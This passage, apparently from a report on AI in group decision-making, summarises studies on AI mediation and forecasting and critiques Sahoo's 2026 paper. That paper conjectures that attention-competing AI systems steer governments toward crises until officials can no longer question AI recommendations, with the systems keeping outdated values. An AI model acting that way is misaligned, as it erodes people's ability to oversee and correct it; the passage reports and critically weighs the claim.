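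AI was less helpful when there was no correct answer. In Parisi, Thain and colleagues' *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real money among charities. AI help did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having it. They said it made the discussion more inclusive, although members did not contribute more equally. The AI help also shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. A public body that used such a system to divide a $1 billion budget could unintentionally shift $55 million.

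Talking to an AI system alone does not seem to be a good substitute for discussion with other people. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that organised public discussions narrowed the differences between Democrats and Republicans, but reports no evidence that conversations with AI did. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that mediation also leaves participants with most of the work, because they have to read, write and return to the discussion.

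An AI mediator could help where people misjudge one another's views, by showing them how much they agree. It would have done less to break the deadlock at COP31, because a country that loses money from any agreement to burn less oil would still lose money if the text were better worded.

### Forecasting

AI forecasts have been improving quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in March 2025 that expert forecasters still beat the best models. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters had an average error score of 0.081 on its public test, compared with 0.101 for the best model. A perfect score is zero, and answering 50 per cent to every question would score 0.25. The institute expected models to catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

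AI can also help people make forecasts. In a 2024 experiment with 991 people, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that those who could consult a capable AI assistant were about a quarter more accurate than those who had a weaker one. An assistant the researchers had told to be overconfident helped too, so people may not notice when an assistant's advice is poor.

A good record on ordinary questions does not prove that a forecaster can judge rare catastrophes. Thirty years could easily pass without a major pandemic, and someone who had put the yearly chance at zero would then appear slightly more accurate than someone who had said 3 per cent. Better forecasts would have done little for governments that ignored clear warnings before COVID-19. They would help more with commitments that take effect only after a trigger, since an early forecast of the trigger would give everyone time to prepare.

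### Could AI make governments more shortsighted?

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that AI could make governments neglect long-run risks even more. In this account, AI systems that compete for attention direct officials towards visible, emotional events. Each crisis takes money and experts away from prevention, until governments can no longer plan ahead or question what their AI systems recommend. Those systems keep pursuing the values they started with, even after people's values have changed.

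This is conjecture. Sahoo supports it with a computer simulation rather than observations of real governments. In the simulation, people's ability to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with the usual safeguards, but these numbers depend on the model's assumptions.

The first step is plausible, because American governments spent far more on relief than on preparedness long before they had advanced AI. But an agency could instruct an AI system to rank dangers by expected harm instead of by how much attention they get. Researchers could test Sahoo's idea by checking whether agencies that use AI to set priorities later spend a smaller share of their budgets on prevention than similar agencies that don't.

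Sahoo proposes requiring a supermajority to change prevention budgets. This rule might have saved California's mobile hospitals, and it could be useful whatever AI does to governments. But it would also make it harder to move money in an emergency or close a prevention programme that doesn't work.
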